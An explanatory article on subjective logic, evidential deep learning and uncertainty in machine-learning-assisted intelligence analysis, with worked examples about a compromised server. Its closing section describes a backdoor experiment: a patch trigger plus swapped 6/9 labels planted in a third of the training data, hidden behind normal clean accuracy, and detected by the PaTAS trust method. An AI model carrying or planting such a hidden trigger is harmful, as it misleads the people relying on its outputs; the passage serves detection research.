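# Subjective logic for reasoning about trust and uncertainty in machine-learning-assisted intelligence analysis

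## What subjective logic is and why intelligence analysts use it

Subjective logic is a calculus for reasoning with probabilities that are themselves uncertain. Audun Jøsang, a computer scientist now at the University of Oslo, first described it in 1997 as a way of modelling trust. It splits each judgement into belief that a proposition is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty, the share that no evidence yet settles. Jøsang calls the result an opinion. Operators combine opinions much as the rules of probability combine probabilities, and they carry the uncertainty through to the conclusion. Researchers have applied the method to forensics, sensor networks and computer security, and the US Army has funded work on its use in intelligence analysis.

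### Reports of unequal worth

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the information available to intelligence analysts as typically "incomplete, conflicting or unreliable". It asks British analysts to give both a likelihood and a confidence rating for a key judgement. They express likelihood in words that a scale called the Probability Yardstick ties to numbers, so "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent. They separately rate their analytical confidence as high, moderate or low, according to how sound and stable the grounds for that likelihood are. A minister who reads "likely, low confidence" knows that the next report may overturn the judgement.

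The British office that sets these standards exists because of how intelligence was assessed before the Iraq War. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key pre-war judgements did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, describes this finding.

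Hughes and colleagues focus on a newer kind of source, the machine-learning model. A model's output may combine material of very different reliability, often in ways the analyst cannot see. One model may feed another, so that errors accumulate. Models also become less accurate as the world changes and their training data goes out of date; Hughes and colleagues cite research that found this decline in 91 per cent of cases. The worst problem for an analyst is that a biased model can steer the collection of similarly biased data and then report higher confidence on it. Hughes and colleagues conducted interviews and an exercise in which 16 senior officials judged a classifier's invented output in a scenario about election security. They found that decision-makers were more willing to trust such output when sources that did not use AI agreed with it.

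In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planning began. The report was false and had been produced with the help of AI, according to sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Agencies are still adopting AI. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists.

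### What a probability of 0.5 leaves out

*Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, a conference tutorial by Jøsang (2016), gives a probability of one half both to a coin landing heads and to Lee Harvey Oswald having killed President Kennedy. The coin's probability is based on a well-understood process and any number of past tosses, so one more toss would hardly change it. But a single new document might greatly change the probability that Oswald killed Kennedy.

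A single probability doesn't record that difference, which matters once the number is used in a larger calculation. As Jøsang (2016) points out in *Subjective Logic*, the book-length account of the method, assigning a probability of one half to an unknown event means claiming that the event and its opposite are exactly equally likely, which takes considerable knowledge. If an analyst with no evidence has to enter a number, the conclusion will look more precise than the evidence justifies.

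A usable calculus has to record ignorance and also keep a probability to calculate with, so adding a value for "unknown" is not enough. Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic has such a value, but its rule for "and" returns "unknown" whenever every part is unknown. Jøsang (2013) applies this rule to a fair coin in *Subjective Logic*, a draft of the later book. The result of each toss is unknown, so the rule returns "unknown" for the claim that a very long run of tosses will all land heads, even though that claim is, for practical purposes, false.

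People treat a known chance differently from a guessed one. In a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg made famous, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the reverse. Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, published in 2001, gives red and black the same probability of one third, but assigns an uncertainty of zero to red and two thirds to black. It ranks the less uncertain of two equally probable bets higher, which makes both popular choices consistent. This result depends on the ranking rule, which Jøsang supports with Ellsberg's own findings, so the example shows that opinions in subjective logic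 can describe the preference but not whether the preference is wise.

### The four numbers of an opinion

An opinion about a proposition x consists of four numbers, (b, d, u, a). Belief, b, is the share that supports x being true. Disbelief, d, is the share that supports x being false. Uncertainty mass, u, is the share that goes to neither, for want of evidence. Each lies between 0 and 1, and together they make up the whole:

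b + d + u = 1

The base rate, a, stands outside that sum. It is the probability of x before any specific evidence about the case in hand, and it settles how much of the uncertain share counts towards x when somebody needs a single figure. That figure is the projected probability:

P = b + a·u

For the opinion (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6), P is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.38.

An opinion with u = 1 is vacuous. It reflects no evidence, so P equals the base rate. An opinion with u = 0 expresses complete certainty about the probability and behaves exactly like an ordinary probability. Jøsang calls this kind "dogmatic", somewhat disapprovingly, because only an infinite amount of evidence could justify it. If b or d equals 1, the opinion is absolute and equivalent to "true" or "false", respectively. Subjective logic therefore includes both probability calculus and two-valued logic as special cases.

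Jøsang draws opinions as points in a triangle. Ordinary probabilities lie along the bottom edge, from certainly false on the left to certainly true on the right, and total uncertainty is at the top corner. A higher point represents an opinion based on less evidence.

The choice of base rate can determine the answer. Suppose a doctor knows nothing specific about whether a new patient has a certain rare disease. With the default base rate of 0.5, the doctor's vacuous opinion would project to an even chance of infection, which is far too high. The disease's known prevalence is a better base rate. One-off events may have no such statistic, and then the base rate is itself a judgement on which two analysts can differ.

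When the base rate is low, an analyst also cannot coherently call an event likely while reporting high uncertainty. Since b can be at most 1 − u, P can be at most 1 − u(1 − a). With a base rate of 1 per cent and an uncertainty mass of 0.9, P cannot exceed about 0.11. In the tuberculosis example in Jøsang's tutorial, a doctor may say with high uncertainty that a patient is probably not infected, but may not say with high uncertainty that the patient is likely to be infected. A British analyst chooses likelihood and confidence separately, so could report a high likelihood with low confidence.

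### Counting evidence

Opinions can come straight from tallies. If an analyst has r items of evidence for x and s against it, then

b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

The constant W, the prior weight, is usually 2 for a yes/no question, and it sets how fast uncertainty falls as evidence arrives. With no evidence u is 1, with two items it is 0.5, and with 18 it is 0.1. When u is above zero, the evidence counts can be calculated from the opinion as r = W·b/u and s = W·d/u. A record of 1,000 items for and 1,000 against gives b and d of almost 0.5 each and a u of 0.001. With a base rate of 0.5, this record and an empty one both have a projected probability of 0.5, but their opinions differ because the empty record has a u of 1.

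The formulas are based on the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is for an unknown probability, given the evidence. Its two parameters work roughly as counts of evidence for and against. The curve's peak narrows as the counts grow, and the curve is flat when both counts are 1. The opinion (b, d, u, a) corresponds to the Beta distribution with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. W is set to 2 so that a base rate of 0.5 with no evidence gives the flat curve, which treats every probability as equally plausible.

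Jøsang's 2001 paper gets from the curve to the opinion by asking that the two agree on average. The mean of the Beta distribution is (r + aW) / (r + s + W), and the projected probability is b + a·u, so

b + a·u = r / (r + s + W) + a·W / (r + s + W).

Jøsang also requires belief to rise with r, disbelief to rise with s, and uncertainty to fall as either grows. Matching the terms then gives the formulas for all three.

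Many questions have more than two possible answers, such as which of four hacking groups is behind an intrusion. An opinion on such a question has a belief and a base rate for each answer, but only one uncertainty mass. It corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two answers and describes how plausible each set of probabilities summing to 1 is. Jøsang's tutorial uses the example of drawing six red balls, one yellow and one black from an urn. With W = 2, the beliefs are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and u is 0.2. If the base rates are equal, the projected probability of red is 0.67. Treating every set of probabilities for the three colours as equally plausible at the start would require W = 3. The tutorial keeps W at 2 because a larger value would make opinions respond too slowly to new observations.

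Statisticians separate epistemic uncertainty, which more evidence could reduce, from aleatory uncertainty, the variability that remains however much one learns. In an opinion, u measures epistemic uncertainty. The coin's unpredictability appears as the even split between b and d, and more tosses will not remove it. Jøsang's book also uses the two words in a different sense, to classify opinions. An aleatory opinion rests on sampling something that repeats, and an epistemic opinion rests on knowledge about an event that may happen only once. Whether a given server is compromised is an epistemic question in both senses. An analyst cannot sample the same break-in repeatedly, so counting evidence about it involves some analogy.

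### Where the method came from

Subjective logic takes the idea of leaving some belief unassigned from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in a 1976 book. In that theory, an observer can place "belief mass" on single possibilities or on sets of them, and mass on the whole set expresses ignorance. Jøsang kept the belief masses and added the base rate, which makes the one-to-one match with Beta and Dirichlet distributions possible. In the 2001 paper, the base rate was only a ratio of possible states, so one state out of four got a quarter; later versions let the analyst set it from statistics. The paper also replaces Dempster's rule for combining evidence, which critics had faulted for counterintuitive results, with its own operator. Unlike some others, Jøsang did not treat belief as a lower bound on the true probability, because he thought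 nobody could be certain of the bounds either.

Jøsang developed subjective logic as a formal model of trust, having found no adequate one while visiting Queensland University of Technology in 1996 as a doctoral student from Norway. He published a first paper on it in 1997 and a fuller one in 2001. His 2016 book made the notation consistent and corrected several operators.

In the book's foreword, Lance Kaplan of the US Army Research Laboratory sides with the Bayesians, who hold that ordinary probability theory can handle conflicting information. He knew of no statistical verification of any belief theory and wrote that supporters of these theories tend to argue from anecdotal examples. He was interested in subjective logic's link to Dirichlet distributions, because it lets the operators approximate full calculations with uncertain probabilities while needing less computation. He considered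 it an open question when they approximate well. The 2001 paper includes a small test of whether two unrelated propositions are both true, where each has a vacuous opinion and a base rate of 0.5. The operator for "and" gives a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.25, which matches the exact calculation, but its standard deviation is 0.25 and the exact value is 0.22. Jøsang took this to be the worst case, since the gap grows with uncertainty.

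Kaplan's laboratory also funded the project that brought the method to intelligence work, Advanced Belief Reasoning in Intelligence (ABRI). The University of Oslo ran it, with the University of Padova as another partner, to extend the theory to Bayesian reasoning and build software for analysts. The collaboration produced *Subjective Networks* (Ivanovska, Jøsang and colleagues, 2015), which generalises Bayesian networks, the standard diagrams for reasoning with linked probabilities, so that they can represent opinions.

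Publicity for subjective logic claimed more than the research had shown. The University of Oslo's *New mathematical logic could have averted the attack on Saddam* reports funding of 2 million Norwegian kroner and quotes Jøsang's view that American analysts with this logic would have seen too much uncertainty about Iraqi weapons. That claim can't be tested. It also assumes that the analysts would have entered their doubts honestly, since the logic can preserve only the uncertainty that people put into it. Butler's findings about the British assessments give little reason for confidence that they would have. In the same article, Kaplan sees the potential to "revolutionize" automated reasoning with probabilities but adds that fundamental questions still need answers.

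### An example: the compromised server

Suppose an analyst must judge whether an intruder has gained control of a certain server. The proposition x is "the server is compromised". Experience with similar servers in similar circumstances suggests a base rate of 0.1, and W is 2. A machine-learning detector that monitors the server's behaviour supplies 16 items of evidence for compromise and 2 against. An outside threat feed, which circulates technical traces of known attackers, such as the network addresses they use, supplies 3 items for and none against.

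| | For (r) | Against (s) | b | d | u | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Detector | 16 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Threat feed | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

For the detector, r + s + W is 20, so b is 16/20, d is 2/20 and u is 2/20, and P is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1. The feed's opinion assigns two fifths of its mass to uncertainty because it rests on only three items. On raw proportions the feed would look stronger, since all of its evidence points to compromise, compared with 89 per cent of the detector's. On the British scale the detector's 0.81 counts as "highly likely" and the feed's 0.64 as "likely".

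The feed's projected probability also depends more on the base rate. If the analyst had set the base rate at 0.5, the detector's projected probability would rise only from 0.81 to 0.85, but the feed's would rise from 0.64 to 0.80. The base rate is therefore worth debating when evidence is thin, but it has little effect once evidence is plentiful.

The matching Beta distributions have parameters 16.2 and 3.8 for the detector, and 3.2 and 1.8 for the feed. Their standard deviations are about 0.09 and 0.20. Before any evidence, the standard deviation is 0.17, so the feed's three items of evidence raised it slightly even though they reduced the uncertainty mass u from 1 to 0.4. The low base rate had concentrated the starting distribution near zero, and the three items spread it out because they pointed the other way. Uncertainty mass measures how little evidence there is, so an analyst who treats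 it as the width of an error bar will sometimes be wrong.

Both opinions assume that their source is reliable. They don't yet account for how often the detector raises false alarms or how careful the feed's compilers are.

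## Turning counts, judgements and model outputs into opinions

In the server example, the evidence was already counted. The detector gave 16 items for compromise and 2 against, and the threat feed gave 3 for and 0 against. Sources rarely provide counts. A detector reports a score, a colleague says "probably, but I wouldn't bet on it", and a vendor quotes an accuracy figure. The analyst has to convert each of these into b, d, u and a, and later steps in the calculation can't correct a bad conversion.

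### Track records and the two constants

For a detector, r and s can be counted from its track record. Suppose the security team investigated 18 earlier alarms like this one on similar servers and found an intruder behind 16 of them, so r is 16 and s is 2. These counts apply only in conditions like those in which the team collected them. If intrusions become rarer and the detector stays the same, a larger share of its alarms will be false.

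The analyst must also choose W and the base rate. Here is what they do to the two opinions about the server:

| W | Feed: u | Feed: P if a = 0.1 | Feed: P if a = 0.5 | Detector: u | Detector: P if a = 0.1 | Detector: P if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
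| 10 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

W sets how many observations the base rate counts for. At W = 10, the base rate far outweighs the feed's three observations, so a large W is cautious only if the base rate is sound. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, describe the default of W = 2 as adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the record. This description is exact when the base rate is 0.5. They think the best value depends on the application.

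The analyst should use the same value of W throughout, whatever it is. Subjective logic recovers the evidence behind an opinion from r = W·b/u, so if one person builds the detector's opinion with W = 10 and another reads it with W = 2, the second recovers 3.2 items of evidence instead of 16. This mistake is easy to make because some authors keep W at 2 for every question and others set it to the number of possible answers.

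The base rate deserves more thought than W. An analyst has to decide which group of past cases the present one belongs to, and a narrower group resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. If the base rate of 0.1 comes from 2 compromised servers out of 20, it is uncertain, and an opinion cannot represent that uncertainty. The analyst should therefore run the calculation with two or three defensible base rates and report any change in the conclusion.

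### What a single performance figure hides

An accuracy figure does not show how many cases it is based on. Herd and Burton account for that number in assessing a network that recognises German traffic signs. They looked at construction-site signs, because a car that misses one may fail to hand control back to its driver. The network recognised 470 of the 480 such signs in the test set, a recall (the share of real cases that a detector catches) of 98 per cent. As an opinion, this is (0.975, 0.021, 0.004), and the 95 per cent interval of the matching Beta distribution runs from 0.956 to 0.991.

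They then used trust discounting to weaken that opinion and so allow for errors in the network's confidence scores. The result was (0.971, 0.021, 0.01), with an interval from 0.94 to 0.994, and they advised engineers to assume a recall of at most 94 per cent. They also considered incomplete coverage, where the test images miss some of the road conditions the car might meet. The lower end of the interval was 0.91 with 99 per cent coverage and 0.70 with 90 per cent.

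Herd and Burton conclude that single figures tend to overstate performance, but their results support a narrower claim. With a base rate of 0.5, the discount lowers expected recall only from 0.977 to 0.976. The 94 per cent is the lower end of an interval, a suitable figure for planning when a miss is dangerous. The discount for poor confidence scores is also debatable, because the count of missed signs already includes every miss that poor scores caused. The published calibration opinion has an uncertainty of 0.0002, but their formula gives 2/482, or 0.004. Correcting this would raise the final uncertainty from 0.01 to about 0.013. They tested one classifier, and they say further work is needed to show how well these distributions match real statistical uncertainty.

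Recall alone is also not enough for the server's analyst, who needs the chance that an intruder is present when there is an alarm. Recall is the chance of an alarm when an intruder is present, so calculating what the analyst needs also requires the false-alarm rate and the base rate.

Pooling hides differences between situations even when the counts are large. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, kept a separate opinion for each combination of weather and time of day. They applied the method to an object detector, a network that locates people and vehicles in pictures, using road scenes from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset. Over all conditions, the detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549. This gives a projected recall of 0.653 with an uncertainty below 0.0001, so the detector's performance looks modest but very precisely known.

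| Conditions | Found | Missed | u | P (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The evidence from fog is thin, but it is enough to show that the detector does badly there, unless those 22 people all appeared in one or two pictures. The matching Beta distribution has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so even two standard deviations above the mean, recall would be only 0.42. Herd and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion, treating the result mainly as a reason for more testing.

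Their results also show how much the base rate matters at each sample size. Moving it from 0.1 to 0.9 shifts the clear-day figure from 0.6499 to 0.6503 and the fog figure from 0.217 to 0.283. In the extreme case, a truck in fog at night, the data held one truck, which the detector missed. Ordinary arithmetic gives a recall of zero, while the opinion has an uncertainty of 0.67 and a projected recall of 0.33, which comes mostly from the base rate.

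To get one overall figure, CUBICS weights each situation's opinion by how often that situation occurs. For people, this gives the same expected recall as pooling, 0.653, but 21 times the uncertainty, because it includes the uncertainty about rare conditions and about how often they arise. If a car's sensors cannot tell which situation it is in, the method divides the evidence by probability, so a miss that occurred with 80 per cent probability in one situation and 20 per cent in another adds 0.8 to one tally and 0.2 to the other. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned clear-day evidence to fog, even a small amount wrongly raised the figure for fog by a visible margin.

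A security team could divide its detector's record in the same way, by type of server or time of day. Splitting the 18 past alarms into smaller groups would give the analyst a more relevant opinion, but with a higher uncertainty u.

In *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues turned the labels that crowdworkers gave to small photographs into opinions about whether the majority label was right. If 46 of 50 people agree with it, the opinion is (0.885, 0.077, 0.038). Average uncertainty fell from 0.29 with five annotators to 0.04 with fifty. This fall is guaranteed because u is 2/(n + 2) for n votes, however the votes are split. Fifty votes on a blurred photograph therefore give the same small u as fifty on a sharp one, and more votes would lower u without making the photograph clearer. Similarly, if the threat feed's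 three items are copies of one company's report, they should count as one item, with an uncertainty of 0.67 instead of 0.4.

### Putting a judgement into numbers

A colleague's "probably" has no r and s behind it. To get an opinion from it, the analyst should ask about likelihood and sureness separately, and settle the base rate before either. The likelihood gives P. Sureness is easier to state as an amount of evidence than as a number between 0 and 1: about how many independent observations are the grounds for this judgement worth? If the answer is n, then u = W/(n + W), and the other two parts follow:

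b = P − a·u

d = 1 − b − u

Suppose a colleague thinks the server is "likely" compromised, puts the probability at 0.65 when pressed, and considers the evidence worth about four observations. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.1, u is 0.33, b is 0.62 and d is 0.05.

If the grounds are worth only one observation, u is 0.67 and d is −0.25, which is impossible. With so little evidence and so low a base rate, P can't exceed 0.40. The colleague may be surer than they admitted, or may be overstating the likelihood. Often they know something general that belongs in the base rate, such as that attackers have spent the month targeting companies in the same industry. If that justifies a base rate of 0.5, the same judgement becomes (0.32, 0.02, 0.67, 0.5), which is a valid opinion. The impossible result is useful because the colleague then has to explain where the "likely" came from.

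Organisations that already rate confidence in words, as the British government does, could assign a fixed value of u to each word. Jøsang's book maps pairs of likelihood and confidence levels onto regions of the opinion triangle. Herd and Burton include this mapping among their reasons for preferring subjective logic to Bayesian networks in safety arguments. Any such mapping is a convention, so a team has to agree on it beforehand, or its members will assign different values of u to "moderate".

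An analyst with no view should enter the vacuous opinion (0, 0, 1). The most common mistake is to enter fifty-fifty, (0.5, 0.5, 0), instead. Cumulative fusion, which adds up evidence, would treat that as an infinite amount of evidence, and the detector's opinion would have no effect on the result. A milder mistake is to express ignorance as one item of evidence for and one against. That yields (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and a projected probability of a break-in of 0.30, three times the 0.10 that the vacuous opinion gives.

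Having conflicting evidence is also different from having little evidence. Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020), in *There Is Hope After All*, give the example of a shopper who reads ten good reports of a product and ten bad ones. The shopper's opinion has an uncertainty of only 0.09. More reports would help this shopper far less than one who has read none. An analyst who records conflicting evidence as high uncertainty will therefore send people to collect more of what they already have.

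Analysts can also easily count the base rate twice. Someone with three items pointing to compromise may add two against "because break-ins are rare", but the base rate of 0.1 already accounts for that, and the addition lowers P from 0.64 to 0.46. The error is harder to see when a source has already done the weighing. If a colleague says 64 per cent after allowing for how rare break-ins are, that figure is a projected probability, and the analyst should subtract a·u from it to find the belief. Treating it as raw evidence, 3.2 items out of 5, applies the base rate a second time and gives 0.49. A track record of confirmed alarms needs no extra disbelief for rarity either, because the false alarms in it already reflect how rare intrusions were.

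### Why a classifier's score is not an opinion

Most machine-learning detectors are classifiers. The last layer of the network produces a raw number for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. People read these values as the network's confidence.

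Softmax depends only on the differences between a model's raw outputs, so (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both become 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. This discards the overall level of the outputs, which could have served as a measure of total evidence. A softmax score is therefore at best a single probability, and an analyst who copies 0.79 into an opinion as belief, and the rest as disbelief, sets the uncertainty u to zero. *ERA* (2026), a paper on language models that answer from retrieved documents, also describes softmax scores as often miscalibrated and overconfident.

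Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir showed how this fails on unfamiliar inputs by rotating a handwritten digit 1. A standard network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, each time with a high softmax probability. Kaplan is the Army researcher who wrote the sceptical foreword to Jøsang's book. Their proposed remedy comes directly from subjective logic.

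### Evidential deep learning, step by step

In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) removed the softmax layer and trained the network to output an amount of evidence for each class. Suppose the detector has three classes for a server's behaviour (intrusion, hardware fault, normal) and produces evidence e = (7, 1, 1).

Adding 1 to the evidence for each class, e = (7, 1, 1), gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, α = e + 1 = (8, 2, 2). Their sum is the distribution's strength, S = 12. The belief in each class is e/S, which gives 0.583 for intrusion and 0.083 for each of the others. The uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the strength, u = K/S = 3/12 = 0.25. The three beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. The expected probability of each class is α/S, which gives 0.667 for intrusion and 0.167 for each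 of the others.

These are the formulas for counts with W equal to the number of classes and equal base rates, so an analyst should adjust the result before combining it with opinions that use W = 2. The same nine items would then give beliefs of 0.64, 0.09 and 0.09 and an uncertainty of 0.18. The network's equal base rates also imply that intrusions are as common as normal behaviour, so the analyst should substitute a realistic base rate. To answer the yes/no question about the server, the analyst adds the other two beliefs to get the disbelief. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.1, the opinion is (0.64, 0.18, 0.18, 0.1) and P is 0.65.

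The number of classes strongly affects how much evidence an opinion requires under the network's convention. In a ten-class example, Sensoy and colleagues show that a belief of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.2 requires 40 items of evidence. With two classes, the same values require 8.

No training example comes with a label that gives the right amount of evidence, so the training has to produce it indirectly. The network learns by adjusting itself to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its output is. For one example the main part of the loss is

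Σ [(y − p)² + p(1 − p)/(S + 1)]

summed over the classes, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p is the expected probability α/S. The first term is the squared error. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as S grows. For e = (7, 1, 1), the loss is 0.21 if intrusion is the right answer and 1.21 if the truth is a hardware fault. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two other losses, based on logarithms of the probabilities, but found that these produced excessive belief and less stable results.

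This alone would let the network accumulate misleading evidence as long as the correct class stayed ahead, so they added a penalty. It resets the correct class's Dirichlet parameter to 1 and measures how far the resulting distribution is from the flat one, in which every parameter is 1 and u is 1. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one distribution differs from another. In the example, if intrusion is correct, the adjusted parameters are (1, 2, 2) and the penalty is 0.32. If a hardware fault is correct, they are (8, 1, 2) and the penalty is 1.60. Training multiplies the penalty by a weight λ, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because applying the full penalty from the start could push the network into outputting the flat distribution for every input.

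In the 2018 experiments, the network's uncertainty rose sharply once the digit was rotated more than about 50 degrees. Sensoy and colleagues also reported that the network beat the leading Bayesian neural networks by a large margin on inputs from outside the training data and on images altered to mislead it. They tested it on small benchmark images and compared it with the methods of that time. Its practical advantage was that it gives an answer and an uncertainty in a single pass, while the rival methods need many.

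Defence researchers took up the idea early. DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, an undated page from a programme on AI for military coalitions, recommends evidential networks for target classification, so that a system can warn users when conditions differ from those it was trained on. The page reports better accuracy when the network passes highly uncertain cases to someone else, though it notes that the tests so far used simulated and academic data.

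### What the network's uncertainty measures

In an opinion built from counts, more evidence lowers the uncertainty u. A network trained on ten times as much data should likewise have a lower u for familiar inputs, but several groups have argued that it doesn't.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, described the difficulty of learning a distribution over probabilities by minimising a loss. Each training example has a label, such as "intrusion", but no record of how sure the network should be. The amount of uncertainty therefore depends on settings that the designer picks, which Bengs and colleagues considered largely arbitrary. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, also found problems with whether training converges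 on a unique answer. They concluded that the resulting uncertainty may rank inputs, but its absolute size has no fixed meaning.

The most exact version comes from Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*. They noticed an error in the 2022 proofs, which had given the wrong entropy to a distribution concentrated on a single point, and proved a sharper result of their own. For a wide class of these methods, training with unlimited data drives the network towards a fixed target:

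α = 1 + η/λ

Here η (eta) is the true probability of each class for the given input, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The formula does not include the number of training examples. Since the true probabilities add up to 1, the strength S settles at K + 1/λ, and u at K/(K + 1/λ). With three classes, λ = 1 gives u = 0.75, λ = 0.1 gives 0.23, and λ = 0.01 gives 0.03. The original squared-error loss also has a fixed target, but it has no simple formula.

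Shen and colleagues checked this by training networks on increasing amounts of image data. Accuracy rose, but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a property of the world, changed with λ. The networks were still good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and did so better with smaller λ. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing the networks to an existing family of detectors that learn to give familiar inputs a high total score and strange inputs a low one. On this account, the evidence is a score for how familiar an input is, expressed in the notation of a Dirichlet distribution.

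The penalty weight λ varies widely in practice. The documentation of *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, gives a final value of 1.0 for a ten-class set of small photographs and 0.01 for the much larger ImageNet collection.

The scale of u matters little to an analyst who only wants a warning about strange inputs, since any score that ranks them above familiar ones will do. It matters in subjective logic, which converts u back into an amount of evidence and uses that to weigh one source against another. The scale depends on λ, a training setting that the analyst has probably never seen. If an engineer divides λ by ten, a network of the kind that Shen and colleagues analysed will produce about ten times the evidence from the same data, and cumulative fusion will give it ten times the weight relative to the threat feed.

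Defenders of the method have replied to its critics. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the high uncertainty away from the training data as an intentional result of the starting distribution and the penalty. That is fair, but it means the uncertainty there comes from the designer's choices. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) recasts the method as a generalised form of Bayesian inference, and reports that its behaviour is highly sensitive to how the designer generates, weights and penalises evidence. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies the method to people's clicks on search results. It accepts that, in theory, the losses favour a distribution with all its mass on one point, but defends the method as a useful heuristic if training stops early and includes a term that rewards spreading the probability out.

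Some criticism of Bayesian methods is also justified. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) observes that the amount of epistemic uncertainty always depends on a starting assumption about the network's parameters, and therefore does not score the quality of uncertainty estimates with a single number. No method, then, supplies a uniquely correct u. But a method should at least give a smaller u when it is given more data, and the review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that evidential networks may still fail to do this.

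Some newer work changes the training. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the original penalty, which resets the correct class before the penalty is calculated. Nothing then restrains the evidence for that class, and the network becomes overconfident. The new loss limits the total evidence. The paper also proves that adding exactly 1 to the evidence minimises a bound on the network's error on new data, a step that Sensoy and colleagues had taken from subjective logic without such a proof. However, limiting the evidence does not tie it to the amount of data, and Shen and colleagues had found the fixed target in an earlier loss with a similar justification.

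*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes a different approach called prior networks, which are trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs to output a flat distribution for them. This works if the designer can guess what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, but in intelligence work an adversary may be choosing them.

Shen and colleagues propose a repair that restores the link between uncertainty and the amount of data. They train several networks on random subsets of the training set, record how much the networks' answers differ, and then train one evidential network to reproduce that disagreement. With more data the separate networks agree more closely, so the uncertainty falls. The method was among the best they tested at detecting unfamiliar inputs and its own mistakes, but it requires an extra training run for each network in the group.

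Without such a network, it is safer for the server's analyst to use the detector's score only to group its past alarms. If 18 earlier alarms had about the same score as this one, and 16 of them proved real, the analyst bases the opinion on 16 real alarms and 2 false ones, so the opinion's uncertainty reflects the amount of evidence.

### Trust inside the network

A network can also be accurate for bad reasons. In 2020, Cheng and colleagues proposed DeepTrust, which uses subjective logic to judge a network by the trustworthiness of its training data and its structure. They applied it to forecasts of the 2016 US election and obtained a trust of 0.21 in "Clinton wins" and 0.5 in "Trump wins". They take this as a sign that predicting Trump would have been wiser. The two figures sum to 0.71, so they can't be the probabilities of the two outcomes, and a vacuous opinion with a base rate of 0.5 also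 yields 0.5.

The later *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) attaches an opinion to every input, weight and neuron output in the network. Each opinion is about the proposition that reliable evidence supports that quantity. At each neuron, PaTAS weakens the opinion on each input according to the opinion on its weight, then averages the results and passes them on. The opinions on the weights start as vacuous and change during training. PaTAS treats small corrections to a weight as evidence for it and large corrections as evidence against it, adjusting for the trust placed in the labels.

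Ouattara and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by corrupting a third of the training images. They swapped the labels of 6s and 9s and put a small visible patch in the corner, so that the network would learn to misread patched digits. The trained network recognised only 1 per cent of patched 6s, but it still recognised 97.6 per cent of clean 6s and 98.0 per cent of clean 3s, so its accuracy on clean images would have raised no suspicion. Trust was much lower for a clean 6, at 0.503, than for a clean 3, at 0.884. In this test they had told PaTAS which pixels and labels to distrust. When it instead estimated the opinions on the inputs from the data, the gap remained, at 0.499 for the 6 and 0.780 for the 3.

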